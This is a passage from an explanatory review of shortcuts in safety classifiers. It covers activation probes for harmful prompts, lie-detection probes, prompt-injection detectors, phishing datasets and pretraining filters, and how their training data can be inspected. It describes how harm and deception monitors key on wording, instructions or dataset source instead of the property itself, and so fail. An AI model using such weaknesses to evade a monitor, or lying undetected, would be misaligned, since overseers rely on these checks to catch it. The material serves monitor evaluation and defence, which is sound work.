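Probes need far less compute to run than a separate guard model because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, the language model computes the activations anyway. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked whether probes for malicious prompts detect harm or only the usual wording of harmful requests. They trained each probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. The harmful prompts came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from another.

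The probes' accuracy was above 98% on random held-out tests, but it fell on new datasets. Across seven language models and two training sets, no probe flagged more than 43.4% of the prompts in either HarmBench or AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged none of the prompts in HarmBench and 1.2% of those in AdvBench, though it correctly left 90% of harmless prompts from a new source unflagged.

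Poor transfer alone does not prove a shortcut, so the team ran three further studies. In one, they trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same data, using only counts of words and short phrases. Accuracy on held-out prompts ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Surface wording was therefore enough to separate the classes, though the probes may not have used it.

Another study used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. Although the rewritten prompts were harmless, the probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of them, depending on the model and dataset. This is strong evidence that the probes did not depend on the harmful content alone.

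Wang and colleagues looked for the patterns that caused the false alarms. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes labelled between 83% and 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of harmful instructions. They found that the probes also relied on trigger words and wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

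The rephrasing result would be easier to interpret if the team had also rephrased the original harmful prompts. GPT-4o's style might make any prompt look harmless to these probes. If so, the probes may have been responding more to the style of the source datasets than to the phrasing of instructions. Both explanations involve a surface feature, but they would require different fixes.

Other classifier types and model layers gave similar results. When the researchers asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The models could evidently distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though the probes had not learned to extract that distinction.

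### More varied data and a classification instruction

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) obtained much better transfer in a leave-one-dataset-out test using 13 benchmarks. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) had run the same kind of test on prompt-attack detectors. David and Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.81 on HarmBench, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes on the same language model had flagged only 7.5% and 29% of HarmBench prompts.

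The difference may come partly from the more varied training data and partly from the measure. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, and a probe can rank harmful prompts above most harmless ones but still score nearly all the harmful ones below that threshold. Their low figures show that the probes would fail if a developer used them unchanged, but the probes' scores may still contain information about harm.

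David and Fomin also appended a short instruction to the user's prompt, asking the language model to classify the input, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the AUC on HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91. Across nine datasets, the average gain was 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, whose probes already did well. For Llama and Gemma, asking for a meaningless label, "A" or "B", worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so the gain cannot come from attack vocabulary in the instruction. David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself. The gain is also smaller when the baseline is a prompt with an appended instruction to read carefully.

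A probe's mistakes can also depend on where it reads the activations. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gives the example of someone asking for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered, but a monitor called Latent Guard gave a false alarm when it read the activations at the end of the user's instruction. Gemma-3-12B refused, and the monitor gave a false alarm only when it read the formatting tokens after the instruction, where it apparently picked up the model's mistaken refusal.

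### Lie detectors

Researchers also build probes for properties of the language model itself, such as whether it is lying or recognises that it is being tested. To get examples of lies, they often instruct a model to be dishonest, and the instruction can become an artefact. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instruction pair, one honest and one deceptive, accounted for 70.6% of the variance in deception probes' performance.

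In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight lie-detection probes from earlier work to find out what the probes respond to. They had three language models answer factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 responses. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant.

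In the original responses, the system prompt (the developer's opening instructions to the model) reveals the label, because every false answer follows a prompt that sets up a character. The researchers therefore also placed the true answers after the character's prompt, so that only the answer differed. Another test separated truth from compliance with instructions. For example, when a prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the correct answer was in round brackets and a wrong answer was in square brackets.

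The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers above true ones. One of the eight earlier probes appears twice because the team also adapted it to chat.

| Training examples | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
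| True statements after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| True statements after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive instructions | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
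| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe: chat statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The composition of the training data explains much of this pattern. When honest and deceptive training examples follow different instructions, a probe can learn to recognise the instructions. The "Did you lie?" probe was trained on such data, and its AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 once the honest and deceptive answers followed the same prompt. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt could not use that cue, and its AUC hardly changed.

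Factors other than training data also matter. The two probes trained on true statements after opposing instructions used almost the same data, but one fell to 0.438 and the other only to 0.824. The researchers used different methods to compute the direction in the activations that separates the classes, and to choose the layers.

Almost every earlier probe failed the compliance test, including those that performed well with the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect this is because developers train language models to be honest, so a false statement usually also breaks the model's instructions. The only earlier probe with a high score, 0.956, performed worse than chance on the original responses, so it did not reliably detect truth either.

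Two more tests gave mixed results. The first showed the model examples in which false answers earned points, which made false answers more likely than true ones. The second assigned the model a character who privately held a false belief. Several earlier probes scored close to 1 on one of these tests, but only the "Did you lie?" probe scored close to 1 on both.

The new probe is trained on the same kinds of chat statement as one of the earlier probes, plus another topic and questions for which the system prompt requires a wrong answer. For those questions, the true answer goes against the instructions and is also very unlikely, so the probe cannot rely on compliance or likelihood in place of truth. A perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising. The rise from 0.885 to 0.976 with the shared character prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

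Some shortcuts probably remain undiscovered. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the likelihood, belief and compliance tests, but its AUC was only 0.171 with the shared character prompt. The three tested cues therefore don't explain that failure. The experiments also covered only single exchanges, but models may drift into a character over a long conversation.

How serious the role-play failures are depends partly on how lying is defined. Someone looking for an intention to deceive may not want an alarm when a model plays a flat-earther at the user's request. Von Klinski and colleagues count such answers because they can mislead people whatever the model's reason. The choice of definition does not affect the failures on the compliance test, because "7 + 6 = 11" is false under either one.

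## How can the data be inspected before training?

Dingfelder and Riess found the leftover chat phrases in DetectRL by reading a sample of the texts. Other artefacts are invisible on the screen or too rare to turn up in a small sample, so counting finds them faster than reading. A sensible inspection has six steps, roughly in order of effort: tabulate sources against labels, read random examples, compare simple fields between the classes, group near-duplicates, rank words by their association with the label, and train classifiers too weak to learn the concept.

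### Sources against labels

Inspection starts with a table that counts the examples from each collection route under each label. This comes first because it shows what the later steps can detect. If one route supplies both harmful and harmless examples, a difference between those examples can't be just a trace of the route. If every route supplies only one label, any trace of a route predicts the label, and no statistic computed on the dataset can separate that trace from the concept the label is meant to capture.

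For *PhreshPhish*, Dalton and colleagues took phishing addresses mainly from PhishTank, the APWG and the security company Netcraft, and benign ones from the browsing records of Webroot users and from Google searches for brands that phishers often imitate. They fetched both classes with real browsers, which removes one possible difference between them. The collection dates still differ, because phishing reports came in daily while the team collected benign pages in bursts.

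Processing steps belong in the table too. Dalton and colleagues removed personal information from the benign class only, partly because a phone number on a phishing page may help a detector. One step deleted query parameters, the part of a web address after the question mark, which can hold user names or session codes. If the phishing addresses kept theirs, every address in the dataset with a question mark would be a phishing address. A quick count of question marks in each class would show whether this happened.

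### How many examples to read

Reading comes next because it is the only step that can find an artefact nobody has thought of. The examples should be random, since the top of a file often comes from a single day or source. If an artefact occurs in a share p of the examples, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random ones is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small.

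| Artefact | Share of pages | Pages to read |
|---|---|---|
| Bad title, Aljofey phishing | 46.6% | 5 |
| Bad title, Crawling2024 phishing | 23.7% | 12 |
| Bad title, Aljofey benign | 15.2% | 19 |
| Bad title, Crawling2024 benign | 2.3% | 129 |
| Any artefact on one page in a hundred | 1% | 299 |

So reading a dozen phishing pages from either dataset would very probably have revealed the error pages. By the same formula, if 299 random pages contain no example of an artefact, the artefact probably makes up less than 1% of the pages.

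Each class and source needs its own sample. Suppose an artefact affects 20% of the pages from one feed, and that feed supplies 5% of the phishing class. If the artefact appears in no other feed, it is on 1% of phishing pages. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a reader would need to sample 299 pages from the whole class but only 14 from the feed.

These numbers optimistically assume that the reader recognises the artefact on sight. The source tag on the horse photographs went unnoticed for years in a standard collection. If a reader overlooks a 1% artefact half the time, the required sample doubles to about 600 pages. If the reader instead needs two sightings to suspect a pattern, the required sample is 473 pages. Opening the raw file as well as viewing the page in a browser helps, because a browser doesn't display a comment such as "saved copy". Readers can also guess the labels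 without seeing them and explain each guess. If a reader can identify phishing from the first line of the file, that line probably contains an artefact.

### Error strings and simple fields

A script can search every example for known error strings with very little effort, whereas a person can usually read only a sample. It should count the matches separately for each class, and it can also compare lengths, titles, languages, file formats and missing fields. Stanford DAWN's *Debugging Training Data for Software 2.0* (2018), a checklist from a university research group, recommends plotting the data on as many simple measures as one can think of and looking for spikes, loners and strange clusters.

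Quartiles alone can show that a simple feature predicts the class. In *PhreshPhish*, three quarters of the phishing addresses have a path of at most 14 characters, and three quarters of the benign ones have a path of at least 17. The rule "phishing if the path is shorter than 16 characters" is therefore right on at least 75% of each class, even though the dataset's developers had cleaned it with some care. The difference may come from phishers' habits, the choice of sources, or both.

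The title filter that Dalton and colleagues used would delete some genuine pages, including a help article on fixing a 403 error, Cloudflare's home page and TinyURL's own site. Losing the help article is especially harmful, because examples like it would teach a detector that the word "error" doesn't mean phishing.

Filtering by status code misses soft errors, which are error pages that the server returns without an error code. Mejia-Escobar, Cazorla and Martinez-Martin (2021), in *A Large Visual, Qualitative and Quantitative Dataset of Web Pages*, collected screenshots of tens of thousands of pages and noticed that many showed suspended accounts, domains for sale or sites under construction. The servers had not returned a 403 or 404, and the saved code did not contain phrases such as "suspended account", so a text search could not find these pages. The team sorted 3,609 screenshots by hand,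 trained a small image network on them, and ran it on another 54,565.

The network classified 92.47% of these pages correctly, but labelling every page valid would have been right 84.8% of the time. Of the 4,634 pages the network flagged as errors, 95% were errors, but it caught only 4,416 of the 8,309 errors in total, so it would have been a poor replacement for manual inspection. Mejia-Escobar and colleagues found the rest by looking through the screenshots after the network had sorted them, which was much faster than looking through unsorted ones.

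### Near-duplicates and the PhreshPhish cleaning

Error pages from one host are nearly identical, so a person needs to judge only one of them. Dalton and colleagues based their cleaning procedure on this similarity. It has an automatic stage (steps 1 and 2) and a manual stage.

1. Convert the addresses to a standard form, ignoring capitals and trailing slashes, and drop duplicates and files without HTML.
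2. Delete every page whose title contains one of the keywords.
3. Turn the code of each remaining page into a list of numbers called TF-IDF features. Each term's number is high if the term is frequent on that page and rare on other pages.
4. Group pages with similar features, and separately group pages with the same title.
5. Take the groups from largest to smallest, pick one representative page from each, and have a person decide whether it is a failed scrape.
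6. If it is, delete the page and its nearest neighbours, meaning the pages with the most similar features.
7. Stop when the budget runs out. A typical budget is one to three hours of a person's time.

Comparing every page with every other would be slow, so step 4 uses random projection. The program draws a random direction and records whether each page's features point along it or against it. After several draws, it groups pages with identical records. Two pages whose features form an angle θ get the same result on a draw with probability 1 − θ/180°. With 16 draws, two unrelated pages at 90° would end up in the same group about once in 65,000 cases. Two near copies with a cosine similarity of 0.95, an angle of about 18°, would share a group only 18% of the time. Copies of one error template can therefore be spread over several groups, so the neighbour search in step 6 is useful.

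Reviewing the largest groups first saves a lot of labour. In the audit of the Aljofey set, verdicts on about 110 representatives removed 8,929 pages. But reviewers may never reach the small groups, so the method can easily miss rare artefacts and errors that look different every time. One wrong verdict can also delete many good pages. Reading a random sample of the deleted pages is a quick way to check for this. If a sample of 59 contains no good pages, good pages probably make up less than 5% of the deletions.

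Dalton and colleagues write that screenshots and records of network traffic, such as redirects, would have helped with cleaning, and they hope to include them in later versions. Nobody can collect either once the phishing site is gone, so a team has to decide to save them before it starts scraping.

### Words that predict the label

Grouping finds whole pages that repeat. It misses a short phrase that occurs on otherwise different pages, and for that the usual tool is pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a word w and a label y,

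PMI(w, y) = log [p(w, y) / (p(w) × p(y))] = log [p(y | w) / p(y)].

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if the word and the label are independent and positive if the word makes the label more likely. In Crawling2024, 90.5% of pages with a bad title are phishing, compared with 47.6% of all pages, so the PMI of a bad title with "phishing" is ln(0.905 / 0.476) = 0.64.

PMI is known to overrate rare strings. A random string that occurs on only one page, a phishing page, scores ln(1 / 0.476) = 0.74 and outranks the error titles on 6,322 phishing pages. Local mutual information, which Tasawong and colleagues used on guard models' training data, corrects this by multiplying the score by p(w, y). The error titles then score 0.07 and the random string 0.00001. However, very common words such as "the" can then rank highest even if their association with the label is slight. As a compromise,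 *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) multiplies PMI by the logarithm of the count instead, which gives the error titles 5.6 and the random string exactly 0.

Testing many words also produces false alarms. If a team tests 50,000 words at the 5% significance level, about 2,500 will seem to predict the label by chance. Ravuru and Srivastava apply a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries, then retest the words that pass on examples they had set aside.

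A harder problem is that the best predictors are often legitimate, so someone who reads only the top of the list may wrongly conclude that the data is fine. In each of two collections of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten words that strongly predicted the label, with average odds ratios of about 5. They were words of praise and complaint, which a sentiment classifier should use. In CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. None named any of the eight demographic groups that the annotators had marked, although mentions of such groups are known to cause false alarms.

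In their own method, a language model proposes the patterns instead. The model sees batches of examples without labels and writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second model checks that the code matches its description before the program tests the pattern against the labels. On CivilComments, the resulting ten patterns covered six of the eight groups, all but "male" and "female".

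Code can also express conditions that a word list can't, such as "more than five list items" or "longer than 200 words". On the safety questions in RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, the method found that an apologetic refusal predicted the label with an odds ratio of 161. The method can't find artefacts that are hard to write as a short rule, such as a difference in topic or style.

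### Classifiers that should fail

Words and patterns that each predict the label weakly can predict it accurately together. To check for this, a team can train a simple classifier on a part of the input that should not be enough to decide the label, such as the length, the metadata or the first three words.

The idea became popular through natural language inference, the task behind MNLI, where the second sentence of each pair is called the hypothesis. The label describes how the hypothesis relates to the first sentence, so it should not be predictable from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues reported in 2018 that a simple classifier given only the hypothesis labelled about 67% of examples correctly in one large dataset, SNLI, and 53% in MNLI, compared with about a third for guessing. The classifier could do this because the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use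 certain words for certain labels. "Nobody" and "no" were strong signs of a contradiction, because negating a sentence is an easy way to contradict it. General words such as "outdoors" and "animal" suggested that the hypothesis followed from the first sentence.

Earlier sections described two tests of this kind. One gave a speech classifier only the length of the opening silence, and the other gave prompt classifiers only word counts.

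How suspicious a high score is depends on what the classifier was given. In the hypothesis-only test, anything clearly above a third is suspicious, because the missing sentence is essential. A high score from word counts is less suspicious, because a prompt's words are legitimate evidence of what it asks for. The 75% from path length falls between these cases. Such a score justifies examining the feature before deciding whether to remove it. A low score doesn't rule out artefacts, because a strong network may pick up traces that a weak one can't, such as faint marks from image compression.

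Stanford DAWN suggests a related test, training a classifier to predict the source of each example. If the source is easy to predict, the main model may become what the checklist calls a "data source classifier". When each source has only one label, however, predicting the source is almost the same task as predicting the label, so a high score is uninformative. The test is more useful on sources that share a label. If a classifier can easily tell PhishTank pages from Netcraft pages, the feeds leave traces in the data, and similar traces probably separate the phishing feeds from the benign ones.

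### Language models as readers

Language models can read far more examples than a person can, and developers have used them to flag individual failed scrapes and to describe how two sets of text differ.

In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone with web search, and had to discard search results that their scraper had failed to load. They extracted the main text of each page, without menus, and gave it to GPT-4o-mini with the page's address. They prompted the model to return 1 if the text consisted entirely of CAPTCHA or security messages, error messages or loading notices, and 0 if it contained any other meaningful content. This method would keep a help article about 403 errors, which a keyword filter would delete.

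The model agreed with a human on all 50 randomly chosen pages, but with a sample that small, the true rate of disagreement could still be nearly 6%. Björkegren and colleagues dropped 17.3% of results because of scraping problems. If failures were similarly common in the sample, it contained only about nine, and a screen that misses a tenth of all failures would still catch all nine 39% of the time. The prompt doesn't mention takedown notices or parked domains, so a phishing team would have to add them. Anyone using such a screen should withhold the label from the model so that it applies the same standard to both classes.

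*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) set out the basic task of finding a plain-language statement, such as "is military-related", that is true more often of one set of texts than of another. For phishing pages compared with benign ones, a good answer might be "reports that the page is unavailable".

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares sets of texts using a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild these activations from a few entries in a large dictionary, and many of these entries correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers pass each text through Llama 3.3 70B, record which of about 61,500 labelled concepts occur in it, and list those whose frequency differs most between the sets. They tested this on film descriptions of different genres and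 on answers written in different tones. A language model rated how closely the top five concepts matched the known difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same), and the ratings averaged 0.75 and 0.8.

The method can also search for concepts that occur together unexpectedly. It ranks pairs by normalised PMI, which divides PMI by −log p(i, j), so two concepts that always occur together score 1. It then discards pairs with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet". In one test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten generated texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method recovered the combinations, while a language model that read the whole set and listed correlations found them only for some orderings of the texts.

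They also found a real artefact in the data used to train the chatbot Tulu 3. Mathematical prompts correlated with the concept "hope" in the answers, because many answers ended with "I hope it is correct". The dataset's developers had put this phrase in the formatting instructions for the model that wrote the answers. Tulu 3 learned to use the phrase, even in reply to some programming questions, while Meta's own chat version of the same base model never used it. The language model used for comparison did not detect the correlation.

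The version they used accepts at most 2,048 tokens, far less than the code of a typical web page, so a phishing team would have to extract the text first. About 4,000 of the dictionary's 65,536 entries have no label, possibly because the supplier removed many harmful concepts. The missing labels matter less for finding artefacts, since most artefacts are harmless in themselves.

It is also unclear whether using a sparse autoencoder is worth the extra work. Jiang and colleagues report that their method finds larger differences than language models do, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested a slightly modified version of the method on the outputs of different models and found that simple language-model baselines were competitive with it. A team without a sparse autoencoder loses little by starting with a language model,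 provided that it shuffles the examples, repeats the query several times, and counts how often each proposed difference occurs in each class.

### What two developers of pretraining filters disclose

Filters for pretraining data are a good test of how much outsiders can check, because they determine what text is excluded from a language model's pretraining. In August 2025, two groups described filters for weapons-related knowledge.

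In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology documents that could help with biological weapons. A list of 6,178 terms selects suspicious documents, and a fine-tuned classifier can then review them. The paper gives the number of training documents by source and label, so anyone can do the first step of the inspection.

| Source | To be removed | To be kept |
|---|---|---|
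| Existing collections, mostly scientific papers | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by a language model | 6,485 | 53,051 |

Documents rewritten by Llama 3.1 8B make up 68% of the documents to be removed and 14% of those to be kept, an odds ratio of 12.7, almost as high as the 13.4 for error titles in Crawling2024. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama turn scientific papers into lectures, exams and articles because they worried that a classifier trained on papers would fail on other kinds of text. But they rewrote every paper in the harmful class and only a sample of the others, so Llama's style predicts the label. They kept all versions of a paper in the same split, which prevents leakage, but the test set has a similar imbalance and wouldn't expose a shortcut.

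The final results suggest that the classifier didn't depend heavily on that style. A language model trained on unfiltered data averaged 39.7% on two tests of the unwanted knowledge. The average was 29.9% with filtering by the term list alone, and 30.5% when the classifier reviewed the flagged documents throughout training. The classifier restored many of those documents but little of the unwanted knowledge. If it had recognised only rewritten text, it should have approved nearly every real document, and the average should have stayed close to 39.7%.

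The paper also reports that the term list catches 98% of the relevant documents with or without ordinary web documents in the test, but its precision falls from 58% to 44% when they are included. The reason may be that some terms are signs of laboratory work in general. A published sample of the list includes "bioinformatics" and a brand of DNA extraction kit along with the names of viruses.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe Anthropic's experiments with filtering out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they generated them. For the harmless class, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary science questions from one benchmark. For the harmful class, a version of the model without the usual refusals answered questions from another.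 The classes therefore differ in model version and question source as well as in harmfulness, much as they do in the guard datasets with refusals.

On this test, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1, at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model had 0.94. But on real data, when Chen and colleagues added the prompted classifier as a second stage after the fine-tuned one, filtering slightly increased the language model's harmful knowledge instead of reducing it. They suggest that real documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones. They chose the fine-tuned classifier alone, and filtering with it lowered the language model's accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

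They also read some of the documents that the filter had flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. The post doesn't give the number of documents they read. Reading flagged documents can reveal false alarms, but the harmful documents that a filter misses are among the unflagged ones. If one unflagged document in a thousand were harmful, a reader would need to read about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one.

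O'Brien and colleagues disclose much more about the data than Anthropic's post does, including counts, prompts and code. The post mainly refers to an earlier paper for the training of the chosen classifier, so a reader of the post can't draw up a table like the one above. But it does report that its synthetic test picked the wrong classifier, which is a useful warning to anyone who relies on such a test.

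### Documentation

Later users of a dataset benefit little from an inspection that nobody wrote down. The standard format for recording one is the datasheet, a list of questions that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It asks why and how the developers made the dataset, including how they collected the examples, over what period, what errors they know of, how they cleaned the data, and whether they kept the raw version. For a safety classifier, the developers should break the answers down by label. A statement that 6,987 pages with bad titles were removed from Crawling2024, for example, would not show that 6,322 of them were phishing and only 665 benign. The datasheet should also list the strings the team searched for, the number of examples it read from each source, and the scores of the weak classifiers.

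EU law requires some of this inspection for high-risk AI systems. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers the data used to train, validate and test them. Providers must have suitable practices for, among other things, the origin and collection of the data, labelling and cleaning, and the search for gaps and for biases that could harm people's safety or rights. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for their purpose. An annex on technical documentation calls for datasheets, where relevant, that describe where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it.

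The 2024 text of the EU AI Act applies Article 10 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The date in the 2024 text may therefore be wrong, and providers need to check the Act as amended. Most phishing detectors and guard models probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so a datasheet would be voluntary for their developers.

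## How can a trained classifier be tested for shortcuts?

Inspecting the data reveals possible shortcuts, such as error titles or refusal phrases, but a team has to test the classifier to find out which ones it relies on. The team can score the classifier on data from an unfamiliar source, add a suspected artefact to ordinary examples, or calculate which words and training examples contributed most to a prediction.

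### Testing on unseen sources

A leave-one-dataset-out test requires labelled data from several sources. The tester trains the classifier on all but one source, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this until each source has been left out once. A collection artefact that occurs in only one source can't raise the score, because it never appears in both the training and test data in the same round.

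In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of Zenity ran this test on probes that detect malicious prompts. The data came from 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, prompt injections, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a language model out of its safety rules) and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless prompts come from sources such as Enron's company e-mails and collections of everyday instructions.

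The main probe was a logistic regression on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin tested it with five-fold cross-validation, a random held-out test that splits the examples into five parts and tests on each in turn. The AUC was 0.996, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets instead. The share of malicious-harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The reported gap between the two AUCs was 8.4 points for Llama, 8.0 for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

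Six of the datasets have official test sets, so the Llama probe's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources can be compared one dataset at a time.

| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
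| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The results also depended heavily on the language model. InjecAgent is a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools. When this set was left out of training, the probe on Llama flagged 98.9% of the InjecAgent prompts, and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B flagged none.

Part of the fall in accuracy may come from using a threshold of 0.5 for every dataset, when the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. The AUC of 0.912 doesn't depend on a threshold, but it compares scores from 17 separately trained probes (two of the datasets were merged for this test). If the probes' scales differ, some pairs of examples will be in the wrong order for that reason alone.

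### Features that depend on one dataset

A separate classifier identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy using raw activations and 96.6% using sparse autoencoder features, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so for these eleven, the dataset determines the label. A probe could therefore use the source as a shortcut, but these results don't show that it does.

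For a closer look, Fomin trained a probe on the autoencoder's features, which are easier to interpret than raw activations, and calculated the "retention" of each feature:

r = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight when dataset i is left out) / (weight when training on everything).

Suppose there are three datasets. A feature that responds to requests for passwords has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 when each dataset is left out in turn. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, so its retention is the smallest of these, 0.85. A feature that responds to the layout of an e-mail has a weight of −1.0, which counts towards "harmless". Its weights are −0.9 and −1.1 without the first and second datasets, but +0.2 without the third, which supplied most of the harmless e-mails. Its retention is −0.2. The negative sign means that the feature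 counts against "harmless" when the third dataset is left out.

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The Llama figure would fall to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rise to 56% with 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts separated malicious from harmless prompts well in the pooled data, so counting how often they occur under each label would have made them look useful.

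A feature can have low retention without being spurious. If only InjecAgent contains instructions hidden in tool output, a feature that detects such instructions will lose most of its weight when InjecAgent is left out, even though it detects a real attack. The 28% and 44% are better read as the share of features that depend on a single dataset, whether or not those features are spurious.

Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because the classifier used other features instead. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

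Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. They included training the classifier to ignore the source dataset, giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and deleting features with low retention. The remedies changed the leave-one-dataset-out result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset had the worst result. It raised accuracy on one set of malicious e-mails by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify the dataset seem to overlap with those that identify attacks, so removing the dataset directions also damages the attack directions.

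### New attacks or shortcuts?

A probe trained without prompt injections might miss them because they are unfamiliar, so a drop in performance on an unseen source can reflect new types of attack as well as shortcuts. The paper only partly separates these two causes.

The most relevant evidence comes from leaving every dataset of one attack type out of training at once. For jailbreaks, accuracy was 70.8% with one dataset left out and 69.8% with all of them left out. For injections hidden in e-mails, documents or tool output, it was 62.3% and 61.6%. Training on other datasets of the same type barely helped for these two types, so the errors can't be mainly due to the attack type being new to the classifier. However, datasets of one type may contain quite different attacks. For plain harmful requests, accuracy was 71.1% and 44.6%, so training on other datasets of that type helped a great deal.

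The Enron dataset is informative because it contains no attacks. When it was left out of training, the Llama probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of Enron e-mails, compared with 0.8% when the training data included other Enron e-mails. Two of the remaining datasets contain e-mails with hidden instructions, and almost all of their examples are malicious. The probe may have learned to treat e-mails as malicious, which would be a shortcut, or office e-mails may just have been unfamiliar to it.

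As the Enron result suggests, leaving out a dataset also changes the mix of training data, which can create a shortcut that a classifier trained on all the datasets doesn't have. The test therefore evaluates a way of building classifiers, and the classifier a company deploys may perform better or worse than the ones tested.

A good result can also mislead, because the test cannot expose an artefact that all sources share. Suppose a detector learns from the Aljofey set that "404 Not Found" means phishing, and the tester then scores it on Crawling2024, the other contaminated phishing dataset. A page with a bad title is even more likely to be phishing there, so the shortcut would raise the detector's score.

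### Designing an insertion test

An insertion test can expose a shared artefact because the tester puts the artefact where it would not normally occur. The earlier tests with a chatbot's opening phrase and with refusal sentences were insertion tests.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" for such tests. Take examples that lack the artefact a and that the classifier f does not assign to class j. The score is the share of them that move to class j when the tester adds the artefact:

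spurious score = P(f(x with a) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j).

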